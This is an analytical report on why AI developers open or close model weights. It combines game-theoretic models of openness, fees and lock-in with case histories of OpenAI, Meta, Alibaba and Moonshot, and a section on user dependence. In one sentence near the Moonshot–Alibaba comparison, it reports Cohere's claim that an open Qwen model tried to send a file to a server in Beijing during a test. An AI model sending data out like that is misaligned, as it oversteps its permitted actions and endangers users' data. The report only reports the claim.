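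Setting the threshold at full openness would be far worse. The developer would lose 0.57 by complying and earn 0.40 minus the penalty by staying closed, so any penalty above 0.40 would lead it to withdraw the model. The developer would pay penalties that fall between these cases, losing money without making anything more open.

For weak models, a penalty can help both companies. In one of the paper's examples, α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Without regulation, the companies settle on a developer's share of 0.53, the model stays closed, and each earns about 0.048. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to exactly 0.6 and earns 0.058, while the adapter earns 0.109.

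The penalty makes the developer richer because it lets the adapter trust the developer to open the model. Under the new bargain, the developer's share, δ, is 0.97. Without a penalty, a developer with that share would keep the model closed and earn 0.092, leaving the adapter 0.003, so the adapter would never agree to the bargain. With the penalty, the developer would earn only 0.042 by keeping the model closed, which is less than it earns by opening it, so the adapter can safely accept. With a strong model, by contrast, a successful openness rule mostly moves money from the developer to the adapter.

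### Adding a rival

The developer in that game has no competitor. Xu and colleagues add one and divide the game into two periods. In the first period, an established developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, and an adapter builds a product on the developer's model. In the second, an entrant offers an equally capable model, and the adapter decides whether to switch.

In the paper's main illustration, the adapter earns 5 for each unit of use, and the established developer can charge it either 2.5 or 0.5. Openness, written η, runs from 0 to 1.5, so it isn't on the same scale as ω. People use a better product more, so Q stands for both its quality and its use. Reaching quality Q₁ in the first period costs the adapter Q₁²/(1 + η₁), because documentation, tools and access to weights make the work cheaper. If it pays a fee of w, its profit is

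(5 − w)Q₁ − Q₁²/(1 + η₁)

This is another parabola, and it peaks at Q₁ = (5 − w)(1 + η₁)/2. A lower fee and greater openness both improve the product and increase its use.

Two kinds of knowledge then affect whether the adapter stays with the developer. The adapter's staff learn the first model's habits and weaknesses, which divides the cost of adapting the developer's next model by 1 + kQ₁. Here k is how strongly experience with one model helps with its successor. None of this experience carries over to the entrant's model. But what the developer has made public also helps the adapter work with the entrant's model, and divides the cost of adapting it by 1 + η₁. For example, DeepSeek built one of its R1 models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so a team that had fine-tuned the Qwen model could reuse its training software on DeepSeek's.

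In the second period both developers charge 0.5 and open their models fully. The adapter therefore stays with the established developer if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

In other words, private experience has to be worth at least as much as the public knowledge that helps the rival. Substituting for Q₁ gives the most open the first model can be without losing the adapter:

η₁ = k(5 − w)/(2 − k(5 − w))

If k = 0.2, this limit is 0.33 at the high fee and 0.82 at the low fee. A cheaper model is used more, which builds more experience, so the developer can reveal more.

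### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Only three strategies can be best for the established developer. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the adapter leave, because it loses nothing by helping the entrant once it has given up that customer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness enough to keep the adapter. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which raises the limit on openness, and opens up to that limit.

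| Strength of learning k | Harvest: profit (openness) | Defend: profit (openness) | Dominate: profit (openness) | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 (1.50) | 6.79 (0.14) | 5.08 (0.29) | Harvest |
| 0.20 | 7.81 (1.50) | 7.92 (0.33) | 7.16 (0.82) | Defend |
| 0.25 | 7.81 (1.50) | 8.64 (0.45) | 9.00 (1.29) | Dominate |
| 0.265 | 7.81 (1.50) | 8.88 (0.50) | 9.75 (1.48) | Dominate |

When learning is weak, the developer could keep the adapter only by revealing almost nothing, which would cost it too much first-period income. At k = 0.192, keeping the adapter becomes profitable, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32. Openness then rises slowly because stronger learning makes it safer to reveal more. At k = 0.237, the developer cuts its fee, and openness jumps from 0.42 to 1.14.

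A developer is therefore most open when customers either leave easily or are firmly attached, and most secretive when they are somewhat attached but could still leave. This pattern may not hold with other fees or revenues, because one or more of the strategies may never be worth using.

### The openness trap

In this game, a law requiring full openness can hurt adapters. Full openness always lets the entrant win the adapter, so the developer has no future business to protect and charges the high fee while it can (Harvest).

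The law changes nothing for a developer that was already using Harvest. If the developer was using Defend, the fee stays the same and openness rises, so society gains. If it was using Dominate, the law replaces a low fee with a high one, and the adapter may do less in the first period even though the model is more open. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the first-period loss is larger than the second-period gain from easier switching. They measure welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

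| k | Strategy without the law | Openness without the law | Welfare without the law | Welfare with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 0.33 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.265 | Dominate | 1.48 | 166.2 | 154.2 |

In the last row, the law raises openness by only 0.02 because the developer was already almost fully open, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.57 to 3.13, while second-period use rises only from 13.93 to 14.06.

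The trap, in which the law lowers welfare, arises in the game only if the developer would otherwise choose Dominate and k is above about 0.257. The analysis ends just below k = 0.267, where a cheap and fully open model would start to keep the adapter anyway and the law would no longer force the developer to give up. The trap is therefore possible in only about 4 percent of the range that Xu and colleagues consider. The possible loss is also much smaller than the possible gain, since the law nearly triples welfare at k = 0.20.

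Small changes to the game's assumptions can remove the trap. When Xu and colleagues let some of the adapter's experience carry over to the entrant's model, the trap disappeared once this transferable learning reached a strength of about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the k at which the trap arises. It also disappeared when published material was at most two-thirds as useful for adapting the rival's model as the game normally assumes. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25, the law lowered welfare at k = 0.26 if running costs were zero, but raised it if the adapter paid an extra 0.25 per unit of use.

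If the entrant has to pay to enter the market, the effect depends on how much entry costs. At low entry costs, the trap becomes somewhat wider. At intermediate costs, the developer can limit openness just enough to keep the entrant out, then charge the high fee in both periods. A law requiring full openness would end this monopoly, and in the paper's main illustration it raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost.

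Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Suppose the low fee is 0.8 instead of 0.5, k is 0.185, and the government pays the adapter 0.5 for each unit of use. Without the subsidy, the developer chooses Dominate, with an openness of 0.64. The subsidy makes high-fee customers more valuable, so the developer switches to Defend, raises its fee to 2.5 and cuts openness to 0.38. Net of the subsidy, the adapter pays 2.0 instead of 0.8.

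### How far the assumptions hold

Both games represent openness as a single number, so neither can explain why developers so often publish weights and withhold training data. In Qiu and colleagues' game, a developer that becomes more open gains reputation but loses direct revenue. But a company that published its training data and kept its weights private might gain reputation while losing little revenue. In Xu and colleagues' game, everything that helps people adapt the developer's own model also helps them adapt a rival's. General training software may help with both, but a guide to one model's quirks mostly helps people adapt that model. A developer could be quite open without helping a rival much by publishing the guide and withholding the software.

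The fees in the second game are also hard to reconcile with downloadable weights. Under Harvest, the adapter pays half of its revenue for a fully open model. If it could download the weights under a permissive licence, it could run them itself or find a cheaper hosting provider. Xu and colleagues leave out both possibilities and study developers that sell access to their own models. Their game therefore fits a company deciding how much documentation to offer with a paid API, or one whose licence makes large hosting providers share their revenue, as Kimi K3's does, much better than it fits an MIT-licensed release.

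The games are also limited by having only one adapter. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models by August 2026, and their makers surely differ in how easily they could switch to another model. A coding assistant closely tuned to one model might have a high k, while a standard translation service might have a low one. A developer has to choose one level of openness for all of them, unless it publishes one model and sells another. The games leave out this very common form of partial openness because they give the developer only one model to release.

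Neither game includes harm to outsiders. Qiu and colleagues include the developer's own cost of managing safety risks, but not the damage a released model might do to a hospital or a bank. At k = 0.20 in the second game, a full-openness law raises welfare by about 98. If the release caused outsiders more harm than that, the law would make society worse off, even though the calculated welfare would still rise. The games therefore illustrate the possible effects of openness before outside harm is counted, which isn't enough to decide whether a dangerous model should be open.

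The players also have no reputation to protect from one deal to the next. In Xu and colleagues' game, both developers open fully in the second period because there is no third period in which a rival could benefit, whereas a real developer expects further competition. The adapter considers only its current profit. A more experienced customer might refuse to build on a developer's next model, however open, if the developer had raised its prices once people depended on the last one. Fear of losing such customers could keep a developer's prices low and its models open for longer than the game suggests.

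### What events could confirm or contradict

Qiu and colleagues' main prediction is that developers open weak models and close strong ones. This can't be literally true, because α₀ measures absolute performance, and open models today are far better than the closed models of a few years ago. The prediction makes more sense if performance means a model's lead over the available alternatives.

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tested whether developers are less likely to open stronger models by comparing major language models with the best open model at the time, using a benchmark scored out of 100. A 10-point lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open the model. This is fairly good evidence that developers tend to keep strong models closed, but it doesn't show why. A model far ahead of its rivals earns more and may also be more dangerous,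 and either could be a reason to withhold it.

In Habibi's own theory, a developer weighs the faster progress that outsiders bring against the immediate income from selling access. He expects openness to be most common among companies that own a moderate share of the products that could use the model. A small company has few products to improve, so it prefers the income. A company that owned nearly all such products would gain little from outsiders, because its own staff would do most of the work anyway. In his data, large technology companies were about 20 percent more likely to open a model than other businesses, which fits his prediction that openness increases as a company's share grows from small to moderate. He argues that language models have so many uses that even the largest companies own only a modest share, so the predicted decline in openness at higher shares may be hard to observe.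 His theory also implies that a developer with a large lead benefits from anything that slows open rivals, including regulation.

Jamison and Yu examined 95 downloadable models from five developers, using monthly adoption figures from July 2023 to October 2025, and found that openness declined as models approached the best available. They also estimated that greater openness attracted more adapters to models scoring below about 0.43 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 (the median was 0.17), but fewer to models scoring above it. One possible reason for the reversal is that few adapters can afford to run a very large model themselves. Because every model in the study was downloadable, the study can't show what makes a company withhold weights entirely. Jamison and Yu's finding that future improvements account for most of the value of openness is a problem for Qiu and colleagues' game, which ends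 after a single release.

Nobody has measured k, so the evidence for Xu and colleagues' game is thinner. They propose measuring k by giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then timing each team as it adapts that model and a rival's. Until someone does this, the best test is whether fees and openness move together as the game predicts.

| Game or theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
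|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Developers close a model once it is good enough to sell without outside improvements | A developer with no other business keeps opening its best model while it leads |
| Qiu and colleagues | After a legal exemption for open models, releases cluster just above the minimum that qualifies | Developers ignore the threshold or go far beyond it |
| Xu and colleagues | A developer with a fragile hold on its customers restricts openness and keeps its fees high | It restricts openness and cuts its fees |
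| Xu and colleagues | As the hold becomes stronger, fees fall and openness rises | Fees rise as customers become more dependent |
| Xu and colleagues | A full-openness law raises fees at developers that were already cheap and fairly open | Their fees stay the same |
| Habibi | A developer opens less as its lead over the best open model grows | Developers open large leads as readily as small ones |

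The timing of a developer's decision to close its models could help separate the explanations. If it closes them just after its model has pulled ahead, that fits Qiu and colleagues or Habibi. If its model is only level with others, and it closes as a compatible rival arrives but keeps its prices up, that looks more like Defend.

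## When have developers opened or closed their models, and does the pattern fit the theory?

The economic theories broadly predict that developers will open their models that trail the competition and close those that lead it. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have each changed policy at least once, so their decisions are a rough test of this prediction.

### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. The company feared spam and offensive output, among other things, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

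GPT-2 wrote better than any other public model when OpenAI announced it. By August, two Brown University graduates had published a copy of the same size, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI therefore had little lead left to protect when it released the model in November. But it also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so a company worried only about safety might have released the model then too.

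In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an API. It said that sales would help pay for research, that most companies couldn't easily run such a large model, and that an API let it respond to misuse. The year before, it had set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. GPT-3 was the strongest language model at the time, so this is the clearest case of a leader closing its model. OpenAI also kept GPT-3's successors closed, although it published the weights of some specialised models, such as its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022.

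OpenAI returned to open language models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 two days before launching GPT-5. People could already download DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in January, soon after R1 came out, that the company needed a different open-source strategy. OpenAI was still one of the leading developers, but gpt-oss wasn't one of the leading models. The theory therefore fits this release only if it is about individual models. If it were about companies, it would have predicted that OpenAI would release nothing.

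### Meta, from Llama to Muse Wonder

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, under a licence that barred commercial use. The weights leaked within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 to almost everyone, including businesses. Llama 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, as the theory predicts.

Llama 3.1 is harder to explain because Meta published the weights even though, in its own tests, the largest version performed about as well as the best closed models in July 2024. But Meta wasn't selling access to its models, so it had no direct revenue to lose, whereas Qiu and colleagues assume in their game that the developer of a strong model would give up a large share of revenue by opening it.

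Meta's releases also became slower. RedMonk contrasts same-day releases of earlier Llama models with a 96-day wait for Llama 3.1. That matches the time from Meta's first description of the largest version in April 2024 to its release in July. Meta was still training the model in April, so reluctance doesn't explain the whole delay. In April 2025 Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but never published the weights.

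Llama 4 disappointed many users. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. Meta also had to deny claims that it had trained on the tests used to judge its models. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Wang's new team then rebuilt Meta's models from scratch.

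Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, from The Decoder, reported that independent tests showed it closing the gap to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that it led only on some health and image tests and fell short in coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools). Meta therefore closed its model while it was still catching up, before it had a clear lead in anything its rivals mainly sold.

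Wang gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that early training had shown elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) gives this some support. It concludes that the safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", which is Meta's hosted product. Some of those safeguards are outside the model, so they wouldn't come with downloaded weights. But Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would also include new open-source models.

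Meta's next decisions followed its competitive position more closely. In July it launched Muse Spark 1.1 and sold access to its models for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that this version trailed the flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding test. On 10 August Zuckerberg promised to open the weights of version 1.2, which Fortune (2026) called Meta's most advanced model on the market. By 2 September Meta had version 1.3, which Wang claimed was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model. Meta still planned to open 1.2 but hadn't decided whether to open 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

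In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder as a closed model and published Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 with extra safety training. Lambert ranked Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and close to the best models from OpenAI and Google. He ranked Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that anyone could already download.

Zuckerberg promised to open what was then Meta's best model. Meta released it 66 days later, but by then it was two versions behind the company's best. A developer that keeps improving its models can lose less from an open release by waiting.

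### Alibaba, from Qwen to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba has published the weights of small and medium-sized Qwen models since August 2023. It has usually kept its largest models, which it calls Max, for customers of its cloud. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, which could give the impression that Alibaba used to open all of them. It did not:

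| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, then described as the flagship | April 2025 | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, with limits on large hosting providers and makers of work assistants |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed at launch |

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model, on 3 August and published the weights ten days later. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Alibaba's Qwen model trailed only Anthropic's Claude series at launch on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. If that ranking is a good guide, Alibaba opened one of the strongest models in the world.

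However, Qwen3.8-Max's lead over the models people could download was much smaller. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek published V4 Pro on the same day as Alibaba's release. Anyone unwilling to pay for Qwen3.8-Max could have used one of those instead. Habibi's theory, which compares a model with the best open one, explains this release better than a theory that compares it with Claude.

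The same measure doesn't explain why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Alibaba said the model beat the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding, but Stan describes mixed results in Alibaba's own charts. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 48.5, while Opus scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba would seem to have little to lose by publishing a model that trailed an open-weight one by nearly 19 points on an important test.

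Alibaba may care less about its rank than about its cloud business. Interconnected describes offering the most advanced Qwen model only on Alibaba's cloud as a way to earn revenue and get users accustomed to the platform. That would explain why Alibaba has alternated between opening and closing its flagship models while usually staying close behind the leaders. The exception is the open release of Qwen3.8-Max, which could have been a response to K3, released only weeks earlier.

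### Moonshot, from the first Kimi to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched its Kimi chatbot in October 2023 with a closed model. Interconnected says it was received so poorly that the company decided to open later generations. That explanation is probably too simple, because the chatbot attracted many users in China in 2024. DeepSeek's sudden success with R1 in January 2025 also gave a small Chinese company a strong reason to publish its weights. Whatever Moonshot's reasons for opening later models, it started out behind and closed, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

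In July 2025 Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, which trailed the best closed models but was one of the strongest open ones. A year later it launched K3, and it released the weights later that month. K3 ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But RedMonk found it in tenth place on the Vals Index, which tests more practical agentic work.

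As Moonshot caught up with the leaders, it kept K3's weights available but added the clause that makes large hosting providers negotiate with it. This gave Moonshot much more control over who could profit from K3 than it had with K2, a change that anyone looking only at whether the weights were available would miss. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights within two weeks.

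If Moonshot had closed K3, it would have had to turn away customers it lacked the computers to serve, and it would have given up the open-release policy that had brought it attention.

### Comparing release decisions with rank

The table sorts 19 decisions by whether the developer opened or closed the model and whether the model was near the front at the time. "Near the front" means roughly level with the three or four best models on at least one major measure.

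| Developer | Opened while behind (fits) | Closed near the front (fits) | Opened near the front (doesn't fit) | Closed while behind (doesn't fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full GPT-2 in November 2019; gpt-oss | Full GPT-2 in February 2019; GPT-3 | None | None |
| Meta | Llama 2; Llama 4; Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | Llama 3.1 | Muse Spark |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen2.5-Max; Qwen3-Max; Qwen4-Max |
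| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | None | Kimi K3; Kimi K3.1 Pro | First Kimi |

The prediction is right in 10 of the 19 cases, hardly better than a coin toss. It is right in 8 of the 10 cases involving American companies but only 2 of the 9 involving Chinese ones.

Several of these cases could go in a different column. If only the single best model counts as being in front, then Llama 3.1, Qwen3.8-Max, K3 and K3.1 Pro count as opened while behind, and Muse Wonder as closed while behind. The prediction is then right in 13 of 19 cases, and all six failures are models that developers closed even though they were behind.

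This suggests that the theory is more reliable in predicting that leaders will stay closed than in predicting that developers who are behind will open their models. No developer in this group has published weights while clearly in first place. OpenAI came closest with GPT-2, but it waited nine months to release the full model. Developers that are behind often stay closed too, because even a second-rate model can earn money from customers who already use the company's cloud or apps.

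Comparing each model with the best open one changes which decisions don't fit the theory. This comparison explains the decisions on Qwen3.8-Max, Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. It does badly with K3, which was ahead of the other downloadable models when Moonshot opened it, and with Qwen4-Max, which had no clear lead when Alibaba kept it closed. Habibi found only a tendency in a larger set of models, so a few exceptions are no surprise. But because the exceptions depend on the measure, someone who chooses the measure afterwards can make most decisions seem to fit.

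### Safety, money, staff and politics

Safety reviews explain some of the timing. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages while it looked for misuse. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after finding biological risks, then gave version 1.2 extra safety training before publishing it. But concern about biological risks can't explain why Meta would open an older model and keep the new one, Wonder, closed, unless Wonder is more dangerous. RedMonk thinks that safety reviews caused most of the early delays and that commercial motives are now a much more likely cause. It reports that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. American developers may be more careful, or may have more sales to protect during those months.

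The need for money fits OpenAI's decision in 2020 very well, but it doesn't explain much about Meta, where it could support either opening or closing. Meta expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and Yicai reported that its free cash flow fell 91 percent to $784 million in the second quarter. That might be a reason for Meta to sell its best model, but Yicai's headline linked the shortage of cash to Zuckerberg's support for open models, and he promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 less than two weeks after the report.

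Wang's arrival is a plausible reason why Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, since he brought in new staff and a new model. But the same people ran Meta's AI work when it returned to open weights with version 1.2 that summer, so something else must explain that decision.

A shortage of American open models may partly explain why Meta released Muse Spark Open. *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told CNBC there was "insatiable demand" for open models from outside China. Lambert observes that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. By his count, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one if Meta and the American start-up Reflection had not announced theirs in October. Meta's model could therefore be well behind Kimi K3 and still be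 the best one that an American bank or government supplier was willing to use. If that was Meta's aim, it opened the model because it would lead a market, not because it had fallen behind.

Politics also makes it difficult to compare companies in different countries. Zhang quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who argues that restrictions on advanced chips have pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models and open releases. Chinese developers have also usually been behind the American leaders. If they publish more weights, the cause could be their rank, government support or their lack of chips. A simple comparison between countries can't separate these causes.

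Comparing Moonshot with Alibaba avoids part of this problem. In autumn 2026 both faced the same Chinese proposal to restrict AI that can generate malware, and both removed material on cyberattacks from their training data. Only Moonshot then published its weights, so the proposal alone can't explain both choices. It may have worried Alibaba more, since the Canadian AI company Cohere had said in October that an open version of Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, according to Stan. The more obvious difference is that Alibaba has a lot of its own cloud capacity to sell, while Moonshot needs other companies' computers.

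### Prices and legal exemptions

Xu and colleagues' game also predicts that a developer that limits openness to keep its customers will charge a high fee. Alibaba instead cut its overseas prices by 25 percent when it closed Qwen4-Max. It had charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, and it charged $1.50 and $4.50 for the new model. Alibaba also reported that the average cost of a task on its internal office-work test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. The price cut accounts for only part of that drop, so the new model must also have used about half as many tokens per task, assuming a similar mix of input and output.

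Meta also kept its model closed and charged a low price in July, when it launched Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, called the model a low-cost competitor. This is less of a problem for the theory, because Meta was new to selling access to models and had few customers to keep. In the game, the new entrant charges the low fee, but it is also fully open, which Meta was not.

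Moonshot fits the theory better. When it launched K2, it charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. For K3, which has a stricter licence, it charged $3 and $15. But K3 is nearly three times as large as K2 and much more capable, so Moonshot might have raised its prices even if it had no strategy for keeping customers.

Qiu and colleagues' prediction about legal exemptions is harder to test. Muse Spark Open seems unlikely to qualify for the European Union's exemption for open-source models, although Kitson presented it as a way for Meta to take advantage of that exemption. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it requires some users to obtain separate commercial permission, as Meta's does. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, a category that Constantin expects to include most frontier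 releases. Muse Glimmer, which is small and uses Apache 2.0, is a much better candidate. Meta could at least have used the same licence for Muse Spark Open if it had wanted the exemption, so it probably valued the right to charge large hosting providers more.

### How little four companies can prove

Some of the nineteen decisions are related, so together they are weaker evidence than nineteen independent decisions would be. Meta made two of them within three days as parts of one plan, and OpenAI's two decisions about GPT-2 concern a single model. It is safer to treat the evidence as four cases, one for each company. If each company's history had an even chance of fitting the theory by luck, all four would fit about one time in 16, so even a perfect result would be fairly weak evidence. In fact, OpenAI's history fits well, Meta's fits in part, and Alibaba's and Moonshot's fit badly.

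These four companies all changed course, but others have not. DeepSeek has kept publishing its main models as they improved, and Anthropic kept its models closed even when it was clearly behind OpenAI. Both cases would count against a simple link between rank and openness. Companies with steady policies may be following a principle or a business model that matters more to them than their current rank.

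Openness can also raise a company's rank. Moonshot became prominent partly because it published K2, and the attention probably helped it raise money and find users for K3, which would make its 2026 rank partly a result of its openness. Companies also choose whether to open a model before they know how it will rank. Meta must have prepared for a closed launch before outsiders tested Muse Spark, so its managers' expectations may matter more than the test results.

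A better test would use many more developers and record each model's position on the day its developer decided what to do with it. A dataset like RedMonk's, which tracks 96 models, 51 percent of them open in some form, could be a starting point. Researchers would also need to record the date of a promise separately from the date of the release, because Muse Spark 1.2 would count as a flagship or an old model depending on which date they used. They would need to treat a stricter licence as a partial closure, or they would miss the main change between K2 and K3.

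## How do users come to depend on an open release?

A developer can't take weights back from people who have downloaded them, but those people can still come to depend on the developer. They adapt a product to one model family, learn how it behaves and build other software around it. If they later switch to a different model, they have to redo much of this work, and that expense is their switching cost. Some users also depend on things the download doesn't include, such as better future versions or a company with computers powerful enough to run the model.

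### Work that fits only one model

Suppose a law firm wants a model to find unusual clauses in contracts. It downloads one, has its lawyers mark the important clauses in several thousand old contracts, and fine-tunes the model on the marked contracts. Its engineers then write standing instructions, look for the kinds of contract the model gets wrong and find ways around the mistakes. They also test how far they can compress the weights before the answers get noticeably worse.

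If the firm moves to another model family, it can reuse the marked contracts and the test questions, but not the fine-tuned weights. It also has to rewrite and retest most of the instructions, because the new model makes different mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this learning-based lock-in. Their game assumes that experience with one model makes its successor easier to adopt. For example, the maker of a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers accept and use those records to adapt the model better, but the maker then has more to recalibrate if it switches to an unfamiliar model.

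Many users leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside them and costs much less to make. An adapter works only with the original model or a very close relative. In a monthly count, Hugging Face found 134,553 derivatives of Qwen models, of which 94,320 (70 percent) were adapters.

### An example of a switching cost

Suppose a company spent $400,000 adapting model A. The developer then releases a successor, and a rival releases a competing model. Adapting the successor would cost $100,000, because most of what the staff learned about A still applies. Adapting the rival's model would cost $280,000, because only 30 percent of the original work would carry over. The rival's model must therefore be worth at least $180,000 more to the company than the successor. If it saved the company $10,000 a month more than the successor would,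 the company would need 18 months to recover the extra cost, and both models might well be out of date by then.

The company has already spent the original $400,000, so that money affects the decision only indirectly, through the experience it paid for, which makes the successor cheap to adopt. If the two new models were equally good and the rival's was free, the developer could therefore charge the company almost $180,000 for the successor before switching to the rival became cheaper.

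| Situation | Cost of staying | Cost of moving to the rival | How much more the rival's model must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $100,000 | $280,000 | $180,000 |
| 60 percent of the work carries over to the rival | $100,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 |
| Only 40 percent of the work carries over to the successor | $240,000 | $280,000 | $40,000 |
| The developer releases no successor | Nothing, on the old model | $280,000 | $280,000 more than the old model |

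A developer that redesigns its models too thoroughly can give customers less reason to stay, as in the third row. In the last row, the company can keep using its model for free, but the model falls further behind every month, and the company will eventually have to pay the whole $280,000. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much work carries over between real models.

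### How much people have built on each family

When a model family is popular, people publish compressed and fine-tuned versions of it and write software that supports it, which gives the next user a reason to choose it too. Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and found that 180 to 210 new ones appeared every day during the first seven months of the year.

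| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, to August | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | About 58,000 |

The download figures for Google and Meta come from Fortune (2026). Alibaba gives much higher figures for Qwen, with more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face recorded about a third fewer downloads and half as many derivatives. Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope, which could account for some of the difference.

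Qwen had nearly five times as many downloads as Google's models but less than twice as many derivatives. Derivatives are probably the better sign of dependence, because making one takes some work. But a student's weekend experiment counts the same as a model that runs a bank's customer service, and about half of all models on the site had fewer than 200 total downloads when Hugging Face (2026) examined them in March.

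Downloads are an even rougher guide. In the March report, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. But automated systems inflate the counts for small models by downloading them every time they test a program, while a hosting provider can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of companies. Hugging Face also can't see use through APIs or copies that people share privately. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, attributes 1 percent of all-time downloads to models with more than 100 billion parameters. People mostly use these models through hosting providers, so the counts miss much of the dependence on them.

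Some people depend on a developer they never chose. According to the AI Wire's summary, most American releases above 100 billion parameters start from Chinese models. A company that picks one of these American models may still need a Chinese developer to publish the next version. Cursor's customers were in this position without knowing it when Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Users also depend on volunteers to convert models into other formats. The Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers.

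All this makes a popular model family hard to displace. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that overtaking Qwen in adoption that year looked impossible, even though several other Chinese companies were publishing strong models.

### Waiting for the next version

A start-up may launch a coding agent that fails at one task in five, expecting the next free model to fail at only one in twenty. Until that model is released, the start-up loses money on dissatisfied customers, and its business plan depends on a release that the model's developer may never have promised.

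AI companies encourage such expectations. In August 2026, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the design behind Qwen4. According to SemiAnalysis, the early release was meant to let developers prepare for the full Qwen4 family. Anyone who rewrote software for the new design then had a reason to wait for Qwen4. In November, Alibaba launched the flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its weights. The preparation may still be useful, since Alibaba could open other Qwen4 models, but developers had to decide whether to do the work three months before they learned that the flagship would be closed.

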